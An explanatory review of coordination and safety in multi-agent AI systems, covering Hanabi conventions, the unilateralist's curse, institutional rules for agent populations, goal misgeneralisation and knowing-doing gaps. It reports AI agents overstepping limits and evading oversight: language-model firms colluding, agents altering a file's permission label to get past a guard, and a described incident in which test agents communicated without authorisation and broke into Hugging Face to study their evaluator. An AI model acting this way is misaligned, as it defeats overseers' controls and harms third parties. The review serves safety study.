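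Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected score J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play looks for the pair with the highest average score when the second player's labels are shuffled:

maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ in Φ.

Φ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi these are the ways of swapping the colours, since the rules treat all colours alike. During training, what one agent sees as blue might be red to its partner, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working and the agents have to find something more robust. Hu and colleagues also combined Other-Play with an extra training task in which an agent predicts whether each of its cards is playable.

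| Training method | Score with its training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so a developer who tested each team only with itself would have missed the difference. Card prediction alone helped more than Other-Play alone, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on a code.

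Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People scored 15.75 on average with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and in 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its score with those agents was a poor guide to its score with people.

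Other-Play has to be given the game's symmetries, and its theory assumes that the partner also used Other-Play. Its success in two-player Hanabi carried over only partly to three players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 in three-player games with copies of themselves, but 17.36 when three separately trained agents played together. The gap was much smaller for the paper's own method, which starts from an agent that uses no conventions.

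More recently, in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can cooperate when different programmers implement the same algorithm. They varied the details of an Other-Play program to produce 22 versions, and dropped 11 whose agents played badly even with themselves. In Yokai, another cooperative game, separately trained agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, with no meaningful difference between the two. This is encouraging, but one team wrote all the versions and tested only one game and one method of zero-shot coordination.

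Cooperation with people and among language models is less settled. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) introduced a Hanabi test with artificial partners trained on a large set of human games, and found that playing well with them is still hard. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), training on Hanabi data brought a small language model to within 3 points of the leading models, but the paper leaves the problem of getting different models to settle on compatible conventions to future work. This problem is probably smaller for copies of one language model, because they start with the same habits. It matters more when a team mixes models from different companies, or when a developer replaces one agent in a working team with a newer model.

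### When one agent's mistake is enough

Agents with the same goal and the same conventions can still judge a situation differently. Suppose five agents can each delete a database that might be obsolete. Deleting it would in fact do harm, and each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five leave the database alone is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The probability that at least one of them deletes it is

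1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it with a random error and acts if its own estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each agent has a probability p of misjudging it, at least one agent acts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows. With 1,000 agents and an error rate of 0.1%, the probability is 63%. The agents are all trying to serve the common good and none is biased towards acting, but harm results because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

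One of their historical examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. Many people in the mid-nineteenth century could have introduced wild rabbits, but it took only one person to do it. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, introduced them, thinking that a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies when any one agent can block a good action. If five reviewers must all approve a useful change and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the change fails 41% of the time. A developer who requires unanimous approval to prevent rash actions therefore blocks useful ones too.

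Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which tells agents in this position to act alone less readily, and they describe three ways to follow it. In one, the agents share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. In another, for agents that can't communicate, each allows for the curse in its own judgement. An agent's decision to act matters only if all the others have decided against acting, so it should estimate the action's value assuming that everyone else thinks it a mistake. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and 1 with four.

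The remaining approach is for agents to keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, removes the bias towards acting. In the database example, it would cut the risk from 41% to 10%. A majority vote would cut it to less than 1%, because at least three of the five agents would have to be wrong. When a vote isn't possible, each agent can try to predict the result.

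These figures assume independent errors. If five copies of one model always make the same mistake together, the risk of deletion is 10% whether they act alone or vote.

Bostrom and colleagues concede, as an objection to their own principle, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who acted against their peers' opinion. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession its main argument against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that in more deferential times the curse may have made up for people's reluctance to act alone. The right amount of conformity then depends on which way a group already leans. Srinivasan and colleagues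 found a reluctance to step in, so AI teams may already lean towards deference, and more conformity could make that worse.

### What communication can fix

Someone who thinks a shared goal is enough might reply that capable agents would talk to each other. Hammond and colleagues partly agree. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse. *Institutional AI* (2026) also treats miscoordination as a failure that can be addressed with technical measures such as communication standards, shared conventions and better error handling.

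A shared goal helps here because it makes messages believable. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can fit in with it, since the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. In the climbing game, A announces action 1, B plays it too, and they receive 11. But at least one of them has to know that 11 is available. If neither has ever seen that combination, they have to agree to experiment together and to keep going when some attempts score badly.

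Communication also solves the problem of private information if agents can share everything they observe without penalty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that making every observation public turns the decentralised problem back into a centralised one. That problem can still be hard, but agents no longer have to guess what the others have seen. Limited communication can improve a team's results, but Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding it did not change the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem they studied. When sending messages carries a penalty, agents also have to decide what is worth sending. For example, a coding agent that records temperatures in Fahrenheit won't mention the unit if it doesn't know that another module expects Celsius.

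A single message is often enough to establish a convention. A car can solve the emergency-vehicle problem by signalling "pulling over to the right", provided there is time to send and read the signal. Hammond and colleagues expect failures to persist where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. Agents also need to understand messages in the same way. The Hanabi agents did communicate, but they misread the hints. Language models have a big advantage because they share human languages, but Hammond and colleagues warn that agents with different interfaces to their tools may still connect the same words to different actions.

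Communication helps least with the unilateralist's curse. It removes mistakes caused by missing evidence and makes voting possible, but Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after sharing all the relevant facts and discussing them at length. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the risky act, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a dangerous discovery. If five agents have read the same evidence and one still believes that deleting the database is right, the outcome depends on whether that agent is allowed to delete it alone.

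## The case that structure matters more than the values of the parts

An agent's permissions determine whether it can delete a database alone, and a developer can set them without knowing anything about the agent's values. Some researchers generalise from cases like this. They hold that a system can behave well even if some of its parts would not, and that it can cause harm even when every part has good values, so making it safe is mostly a matter of designing the rules that combine the parts.

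### Properties that parts don't pass on

Someone can know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, and how to program the processor to train a neural network, and still not know why the trained network gives the answers it does. Interpretability, the property of being understandable to people, is therefore not composable, meaning that a system can lack it even though all its parts have it.

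A system can also be made entirely of tools without being a tool itself. A transistor has no aims and makes no plans, but if AI agents can run on ordinary computers, people can build agents out of transistors. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* proposes that a thing is corrigible exactly to the extent that it is useful to think of it as a tool. By that definition, corrigible parts don't guarantee a corrigible whole, since an AI that resists correction could run on transistors that work exactly as intended.

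Alignment is a harder case because agents, unlike transistors, can think about the whole system. If every agent wants the team to behave well and can predict how its actions will combine with everyone else's, each will choose actions that make the team behave well. This argument is decent for very capable agents, but it fails if they can't model the whole system. People in large organisations usually can't, because the work requires too many specialised skills and too much local knowledge that never reaches a manager's reports. Yudkowsky's well-meaning operators of a Turing machine are an extreme example. Likewise, an inspector could check every logic gate in a processor and find nothing wrong even while the processor was running malicious software.

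Some safety plans divide a task into tiny pieces so that people can check each one. Smaller pieces are easier to check, but more of the system's behaviour then depends on how they fit together. If ten thousand researchers each explained one small circuit in a neural network, someone would still have to work out what the circuits do together.

One reply is that transistors have no goals, yet people build reliable machines from them. Chip factories and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, also have enormous numbers of parts, and people keep them working. Combining parts safely may be mostly an engineering task, and the greater worry may be that it is easier to build an equally powerful system that nobody understands. Sceptics answer that people don't understand even chip factories and the Linux kernel well enough to guarantee much about them.

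The reply shows that safe composition is possible, but it also supports the structural view. A calculator gives correct answers because engineers arranged its transistors correctly, and better transistors wouldn't fix a mistake in the wiring diagram.

How well the comparison with transistors applies to AI agents probably depends on what the parts pass to each other. Transistors exchange high and low voltages, whose effects engineers can predict. Language-model agents mostly exchange ordinary language, and optimists and pessimists disagree about whether it conveys meaning reliably enough. Two agents will rarely disagree about what a tree is, but a customer can easily fail to explain to a seller what they want. Anthropic's lead agent failed in much the same way when it asked its sub-agents to research a chip shortage.

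### Reliable groups of unreliable parts

Redundancy can make a system more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a program is safe, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

If three agents each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If the agents are copies that all make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%.

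Most groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the reviewers all make the same judgement in a fraction c of cases and judge independently in the rest. The majority of three is then right with probability

0.9c + 0.972(1 − c).

Suppose three AI reviewers are each right 90% of the time and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the vote is right 97.2% of the time. If they all give the same answer in a fraction c of cases and err independently in the rest, the vote is right 93.6% of the time when c is one half. Adding reviewers can remove almost all the errors in the independent cases but none in the shared ones, so the error rate can't fall below 0.1c. With c at one half, even a thousand reviewers would reach the wrong decision about 5% of the time.

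This happens even among reviewers who think differently, if they find the same cases hard. If every reviewer is right about the easiest 80% of programs and can only guess about the other 20%, each is right 90% of the time. A majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one guess, so voting doesn't help. Voting can lower accuracy if the hard cases are misleading. Suppose the reviewers are always right about seven programs in eight, but each has only a 20% chance of being right about the eighth. Each is still right 90% of the time, while a majority of three is right 88.8% of the time.

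In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) suggests making reviewers' errors more independent by choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and by recording each judgement before the reviewers see one another's. He doesn't measure how much this would help.

Redundancy can also protect a system against bad values. If a payment requires approval from two agents, a dishonest agent can't make it alone. But the protection disappears if both agents are dishonest in the same way, and two copies of a flawed model might approve the same theft without communicating.

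### Agents made of separate modules

So far each part has had its own values, but some systems divide among their parts the things an agent needs to act effectively. These are goals, knowledge of its situation, the ability to plan and the power to act, all of which a person has. A doctor treating a patient in a coma, for example, supplies the knowledge, planning and action but follows the patient's wishes. A web designer can plan and build a site to a client's brief without knowing why the client wants it.

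A developer could build an AI system along the same lines. A text file states the goal, one model gathers information, another proposes plans, and an ordinary program carries out the plans that a person approves. The planning model might have no goal of its own. People can work out how a burglar would get into their house without wanting to burgle it, and in principle a model could do the same. If someone rewrites the file, the same modules will serve a different goal. The system's behaviour then depends heavily on who can edit the file and which actions the program will carry out.

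Developers may find it hard to keep these functions apart. Training a model to be a strong general planner might also give it aims, or a developer might secretly add some. Its plans could then serve those aims instead of the written goal. Even a planner with no hidden aims may never suggest certain kinds of plan. Splitting the system also takes extra work, because each module needs enough context from the others.

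People can read a written goal and restrict a program's permissions much more easily than they can work out a neural network's goal. Cosmos Institute's *Of Swarms and Sand Gods* makes a similar case for dividing work among several agents. Developers can monitor what passes between the agents and limit what each can do, whereas relying on a single agent is like trusting one supposedly benevolent king.

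### Institutions for AI agents

Researchers have started to design such rules for whole populations of agents. They borrow the word "institution" from social science, where it means the rules for who may do what, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone breaks a rule.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, propose that such agents trade services inside a controlled market with four layers of protection:

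- market rules, such as tamper-proof records, limits on each agent's access, and automatic halts when activity becomes dangerous;
- minimum safety standards for every agent that enters;
- monitoring by people and software;
- outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance.

One proposed market rule would make agents pay for the harm they do to others. An agent that fills a shared database with material that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because it makes everyone else's searches worse. For risky tasks, an agent might have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

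Tomašev and colleagues say their layers of safeguards would be robust if their failures were largely uncorrelated. Four layers that each missed 10% of dangerous events would together let through one event in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same events. Monitors that run on the same model as the agents, for example, may miss the failures they are meant to catch. The proposal rests on argument and comparisons with financial markets rather than experiments, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need development.

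*Institutional AI* takes up this proposal and examines which environments would make following the rules the best choice for an agent, whatever its goals. Its main device is a governance graph, which publicly lists the statuses an agent can have, such as "clear" or "penalised", the events that move an agent between them, and the consequences of each move.

*Institutional AI* tested this in a simulated market with two products and two firms, each run by a language model. In every round the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. The firms could collude by each taking one product and leaving the other to their rival. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) and ran 90 simulations under each of three sets of rules.

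| Rules | Average collusion score | Simulations scoring 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 71.1% |
| Written ban on collusion | 3.02 | 68.9% |
| Governance graph with penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Under the governance graph, a program watched for signs of collusion and could issue warnings, fine a firm between 35% and 100% of its profits for the round, or suspend it. Once the market recovered, firms could earn credits towards smaller fines. Severe collusion fell from 50% of simulations to 5.6%, and the average score fell in all six combinations of models. The models were the same under all three sets of rules, so the difference came from the rules.

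This is good evidence that structure can change behaviour a lot, but it has two limits. The program monitored the same statistics that went into the collusion score, so firms that avoided fines would tend to score better almost automatically. The firms were also supposed to compete with each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether penalties would help agents that already share a goal and fail for other reasons.

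In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues discuss agents that share limited resources, such as computing power, databases and open-source code. They call these resources "artificial commons" because agents can overuse them as people overuse common land.

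A small example shows how harmless actions can add up to harm. Suppose a battery-like reserve holds R units of energy, can hold at most 100, and changes each day by

0.4R(1 − R/100) − total withdrawals.

In a simple example, a shared energy reserve starts at 50 units, the level at which it regains its maximum of 10 units a day. One agent could take 3 units a day indefinitely. If four agents each take 3, they remove 12 a day, so the reserve shrinks and regains less each day. It is empty on the fourteenth day, although each agent could have taken 2.5 units a day indefinitely. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports a failure of this kind, in which four language-model agents drew too much from a shared energy reserve even though preserving it was compatible with their own longer-term interests.

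The workshop paper therefore recommends testing each model together with the institution it works in, and varying the resource, the mix of agents, the enforcement and the ways to repair a breakdown. It calls for sanctions that agents can understand and that are legitimate, proportionate and reversible, rather than simply more punishment. The paper sets out a research programme and has no experiments of its own.

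Törnberg's proposal is at a similar stage. He offers seven principles and applies them to AI agents that do scientific research. Agents can write papers much faster than reliable reviewers can check them, so one of his rules would have operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them to submit papers. He wants researchers to give matched groups of agents different rules and compare the results.

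*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* sorts the failures found in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs into problems that organisation researchers think every organisation faces, and reports an almost perfect fit. The fit makes it reasonable to borrow ideas from human organisations, but it is weak evidence that any particular remedy will work, because categories broad enough for every organisation will fit most failures.

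### Who keeps the rules

The main objection to the structural view is that the parts have to carry out the rules. A rule that reviewers must reject unsafe code achieves nothing if they can't recognise unsafe code, or if they recognise it and approve it anyway. The same goes for appointing a safety lead or opening a group chat. Structure can't replace competence and willingness in the parts if it works only when they have both.

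Defenders can reply that some rules require very little of the agents they govern. In the simulated market, the program that detected collusion used fixed thresholds and no language model. The firms only had to care about their own profits, not about consumers.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) gives further support to both sides. In its simulated workflows, an agent could pass a restricted file to an outside organisation that would do the job better. A detailed written rule was enough to stop the agents from trying. A guard program that traced permissions back to their source also prevented every breach, although some agents did try. A weaker guard checked only the file's current permission label, so some models changed the label and then sent the file. Other models never did this, so the character of the individual models still mattered when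 the guard could be bypassed.

The written rule may have worked better here than in the simulated market because an agent could obey it by asking for approval and still do almost as well, whereas the firms had to give up profits they had been told to maximise. The study has a single author. Only one agent in each workflow made decisions, so the results provide little evidence about how agents behave together.

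Fixed programs can enforce only what people can define in advance. A program can calculate a firm's market share, but it can't easily decide whether a research report is honest. Tomašev and colleagues accept that complex tasks would need AI judges, which would themselves need protection from manipulation. They also expect advanced agents to stay just below any known threshold, so they want some thresholds to be hidden and to change. Hidden thresholds are hard to combine with *Institutional AI*'s public rules, which work by letting agents see the penalty for a breach. Central enforcement is also dangerous because whoever captures it, human or AI, could switch the protections off or turn them against others.

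Agents can also create structure that nobody designed. In a July 2026 incident described by Törnberg, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised way to communicate, divided up tasks and developed their own conventions. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the system that was evaluating them.

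Few people who propose institutions claim that values stop mattering. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent in their market to be individually aligned, and Cosmos Institute agrees that dividing up the work doesn't remove the need for aligned models. They argue only that good agents also need good rules, and that developers have neglected the rules.

How much the parts need to understand to follow a rule depends on what the rule refers to. Termites can repair a mound without understanding it, because they respond to things they can sense, such as a gust of air. An agent told to stop any plan that would endanger patients has to recognise the danger, so it can't follow the rule without understanding the goal.

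## Whether a part that is given the goal understands it and acts on it

The argument that a shared goal is enough assumes that each part acts on the goal. If parts often don't, a developer has to fix the parts or build a structure that relies less on them.

Agents that are given a goal can fail to achieve it in at least three ways. Training may reward the right goal but produce an agent that pursues a different one. An agent may know what the goal requires but do something else. Or every agent may act on the goal, but some may lack a fact they need that another agent has.

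### Rewarded for one goal, pursuing another

An AI can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The AI learns an aim that earns high reward in training, then keeps pursuing it competently in new situations where the results are bad. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with specification gaming, where the objective that designers write down has a flaw they didn't foresee.

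*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the classic case, an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The agent had always been rewarded for reaching the coin, but during training it could earn the same reward by heading right.

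*Institutional AI* describes a similar result. An agent needed keys to open chests, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal needs a different remedy from one that is incompetent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and then scoring them. Better predictions would normally help it cope with new situations, but if the scoring is biased, they can make it more effective at reaching the wrong result.

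*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scores agents on both the intended goal and a suspected substitute, using levels where the two goals reward different behaviour. An agent that scores badly on the intended goal but well on the substitute is probably pursuing the substitute, while one that scores badly on both probably can't cope with the level. In levels with keys and chests, a substitute goal is hard to define, so the researchers count keys instead. The mouse in these levels can reach at most three chests, so if it carries more than three keys, it is probably putting too much weight on collecting them.

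Those experiments used agents that learned simple games. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built language models that fail in a related way. They start from an idealised model that mixes several policies. Policy πᵢ produces a share wᵢ of the answers, so the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x).

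Each share depends on an adjustable score ηᵢ, and a higher score gives a larger share. Let rᵢ be policy i's average reward on the training tasks and r̄ the average for the whole mixture. Training then changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy that earns less than the highest training reward eventually disappears. This result doesn't depend on how the policies behave on other tasks. If two policies tie for the highest reward, rᵢ − r̄ is the same for both, so the one with the larger share gets the larger boost and pulls further ahead. Heading right and fetching the coin tie for the highest reward in CoinRun training. If that training worked like the idealised model, the agent would end up with whichever of the two it leaned towards at the start.

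In the main experiment, the researchers taught Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to respond to multiple-choice questions as either Alice or Bob. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. At first the model used each name about half the time. After the researchers trained it only on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers, it answered only as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

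Another version labelled tasks with years. Training on 2025 tasks left the model performing poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks.

Because the researchers planted the bad policies, these results show that a correct reward can select a bad policy, but not how often this happens in ordinary training. In a team, this might happen to a coding agent trained only on projects where finishing its own module quickly raised the team's score. The agent could learn to aim for finishing modules rather than for the team's score, and the developers might not find out until a project where it should have stopped to ask a question.

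### Knowing what to do and doing something else

A language model can often describe the goal and the right way to reach it, which a CoinRun agent can't do. It would be natural to assume that the model then acts on the description. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested a version of this assumption using theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think or will do. They call it literal theory of mind when an agent predicts its partner's behaviour, and functional theory of mind when it adapts its own behaviour to the partner. They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent misses over T rounds compared with the best possible response to that partner:

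regret = Σₜ (r*ₜ − rₜ).

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward from the best response.

Riemer and colleagues' simplest test was 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Always playing Paper against constant Rock scores 1 per round, while random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had made the best reply to its own predictions.

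| Player | Correct predictions | Actual regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Testing how well a model predicts what will happen in a game is a poor guide to how well it plays, and the reverse is also true. Llama 2 predicted correctly almost every time but played hardly better than at random. The DeepSeek model, which its developers had trained to reason step by step, played very well despite predicting poorly.

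*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts and processes its answers. One possible explanation is that the harness asks for a prediction in one call and a move in another, so the prediction may be missing from the prompt for the move. But when Riemer and colleagues put Mixtral's prediction into that prompt, its regret was 0.643, no better than before. When they told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to play, its regret was 0.238, still well above that of the simple program, which had to learn the opponent's behaviour from scratch. Riemer and colleagues think the models had trouble reasoning over the long record of earlier rounds.

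The reasoning model did less well when its partner's moves responded to its own. Against partners that played a kind of tit-for-tat, its regret rose to 0.906 in Rock, Paper, Scissors and was 4.789 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to end up in the same place but prefer different places, its regret against these partners was only 0.045, compared with 0.468 for the simple program. Battle of the Sexes is the closest of the three games to a team with a shared goal, so the gap may matter less for such teams than the Rock, Paper, Scissors results suggest.

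Researchers call the wider problem the knowing-doing gap. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied it in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* using Google's Gemma 2 models. The models had 50 turns to earn as much as possible by pressing buttons with different unknown average payouts. A good player tries unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, 64% of their actions were still greedy, meaning that they pressed the best button they had already tried. With ten buttons, the largest model tried only 65% of them on average. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning and the resulting rewards made them explore more and narrowed the gap.

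Newer models still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looked inside language models as they played games with hidden information. The models often had useful information about the hidden state of the game, but they didn't retain it stably or use it reliably to choose moves. There was also a gap between their moves and their stated beliefs. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, that gap largely disappeared in games with two possible actions but returned in games with three.

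*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the correct next step but the final decision didn't reflect it. Sometimes a model listed the right treatment among several acceptable ones and then asked for more information, or identified the decisive biomarker but still offered several treatments side by side. These figures may overstate the gap, since a model can mention the right treatment without knowing that it is right. Asking for another opinion can also be sensible, because in medicine committing to the wrong option usually does much more harm than a delay.

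The effect of a gap between knowing and acting is harder to judge over a long task. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), an agent restocks an inventory for 26 weeks and has to infer six changing hidden factors from noisy weekly signals. *STOCKTAKE* compares the agent with a reference player that sees almost exactly what the agent sees and draws the best conclusions from it. Comparing the agent with a player that could see the factors would not distinguish losses from not knowing them from losses from not acting on them. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than a simple rule that ignores the signals, and 1 if it matches the reference player. The researchers also use the agent's written reasoning to separate mistakes about the hidden factors from failures to act on a correct view of them.

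The coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' team noticed a harm but kept to their tasks. This doesn't clearly show a gap between knowing and doing, since they may just have been following instructions.

### Facts that stay with one agent

A team can also fail when every agent understands the goal and acts on what it knows. Psychologists have studied this in people since the 1980s with hidden-profile experiments. All members share some facts, which favour a wrong choice. Each member also has facts that nobody else has, and only the combined facts point to the right choice. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of these experiments, which found that groups spent much more time discussing shared facts than facts that only one member had. These groups were also much less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

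Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted the method for language models. In one of their tasks, four agents choose a place of safety in an emergency. They all know that West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies, and that East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also has one private fact:

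- Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- Agent 2 knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

None of these facts rules out a destination by itself. The first two together mean the bridge is about to flood, and the other two suggest the tunnel is unsafe. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway. Agent 2 may want everyone to survive and still not mention the dam, because it can't tell that the dam matters until it hears about the river.

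Li and colleagues ran 65 tasks of this kind on 15 models. After discussion, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Groups of people had the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% with all the facts. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were right 23.3% of the time after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts.

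The researchers then had every agent disclose all its facts in the first round of 18 tasks. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could evidently reason with the facts once they had them. Only telling agents to share everything worked less well, and GPT-4.1 reached just 46.7% in the three-task test. The tests used different sets of tasks, but the agents may have understood the instruction and followed it only partly, which would be another knowing-doing gap.

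A fixed procedure helped more. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% this way, and two Gemini models reached 72.7% and 74.3%. This is good evidence for the structural position, because the procedure didn't change the agents' goal or the models, or tell the agents that their facts differed.

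Telling one of four agents to argue against the rest raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Discussion improved accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven.

The tasks are meant to mislead, so these results don't show how often real teams fail this way. The models are also from 2025, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, already reached 67.1%. But when an orchestrator divides a task, some agents automatically end up with facts that others lack, and the orchestrator can fail to tell a sub-agent about an ethical constraint as easily as about a technical detail.

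### A model of agents that misread their roles

In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for many failures in systems where an orchestrator creates agents and assigns their roles. They argue that agents follow an implicit proxy aim, a general sense of what a good response is that every copy of a model gets from training. A short role description may be too weak to override it. An agent whose only job is to check a solution might then solve the problem again, because its training mostly rewarded solving problems.

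In their model, each agent has a role type θ, such as "strict verifier", which determines the value U(s, a; θ) of taking action a in situation s. The agent can't observe θ directly. It starts with some beliefs about its role, updates them using evidence Y, which includes its instructions and what it has seen so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected value:

a = arg max Σ_θ P(θ | Y) · U(s, a; θ).

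An error is decisive if a different action at that step would have turned the team's failure into a success. Ye and colleagues use the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where an agent makes a decisive error because the action looked best under its generic beliefs, even though its actual role called for a different one.

Their theorem compares two agents with different roles. Suppose the agents' initial beliefs differ by at most ε₁, the probabilities they give the evidence under each role differ by at most ε₂, and both consider the evidence at least ζ likely overall. Then their final beliefs differ by at most

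δ = κ(2ε₁ + ε₂),

where κ is proportional to 1/ζ. Ye and colleagues conclude that the agents will choose different actions with probability at most δ. If their roles require different actions, at least one of them will therefore be wrong with probability at least 1 − δ.

This conclusion also needs the assumption that neither agent is close to a tie between roles. Without it, agents with similar beliefs can act differently. Suppose the only possible roles are solver and verifier. One agent thinks it is 51% likely to be the solver, the other thinks it is 49% likely, and the evidence doesn't change either belief. Their beliefs differ by 0.02, so according to the theorem they should act differently at most about 4% of the time. But if each takes the role it thinks more likely, one will solve and the other will verify every time.

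Ye and colleagues also say that weak evidence (a small ζ) keeps the agents' beliefs close together. But in their formula a small ζ makes δ larger, so the theorem guarantees less.

Ye and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive. The team gave three agents competition maths problems and told one to solve each problem, another to check the solution without solving the problem again, and the third only to format the answer. In 58.3% of comparisons, two agents did essentially the same thing, and only 34.2% of turns fitted the agent's role. The team then added feedback from a small separate model they had trained to identify which agent went wrong, at which step, and how to fix the error. The overlap fell to 29.5%, and 59.6% of turns fitted the role. Feedback from the agents' own model helped less, which makes sense if a copy of that model has the same generic aim as the agent it reviews.

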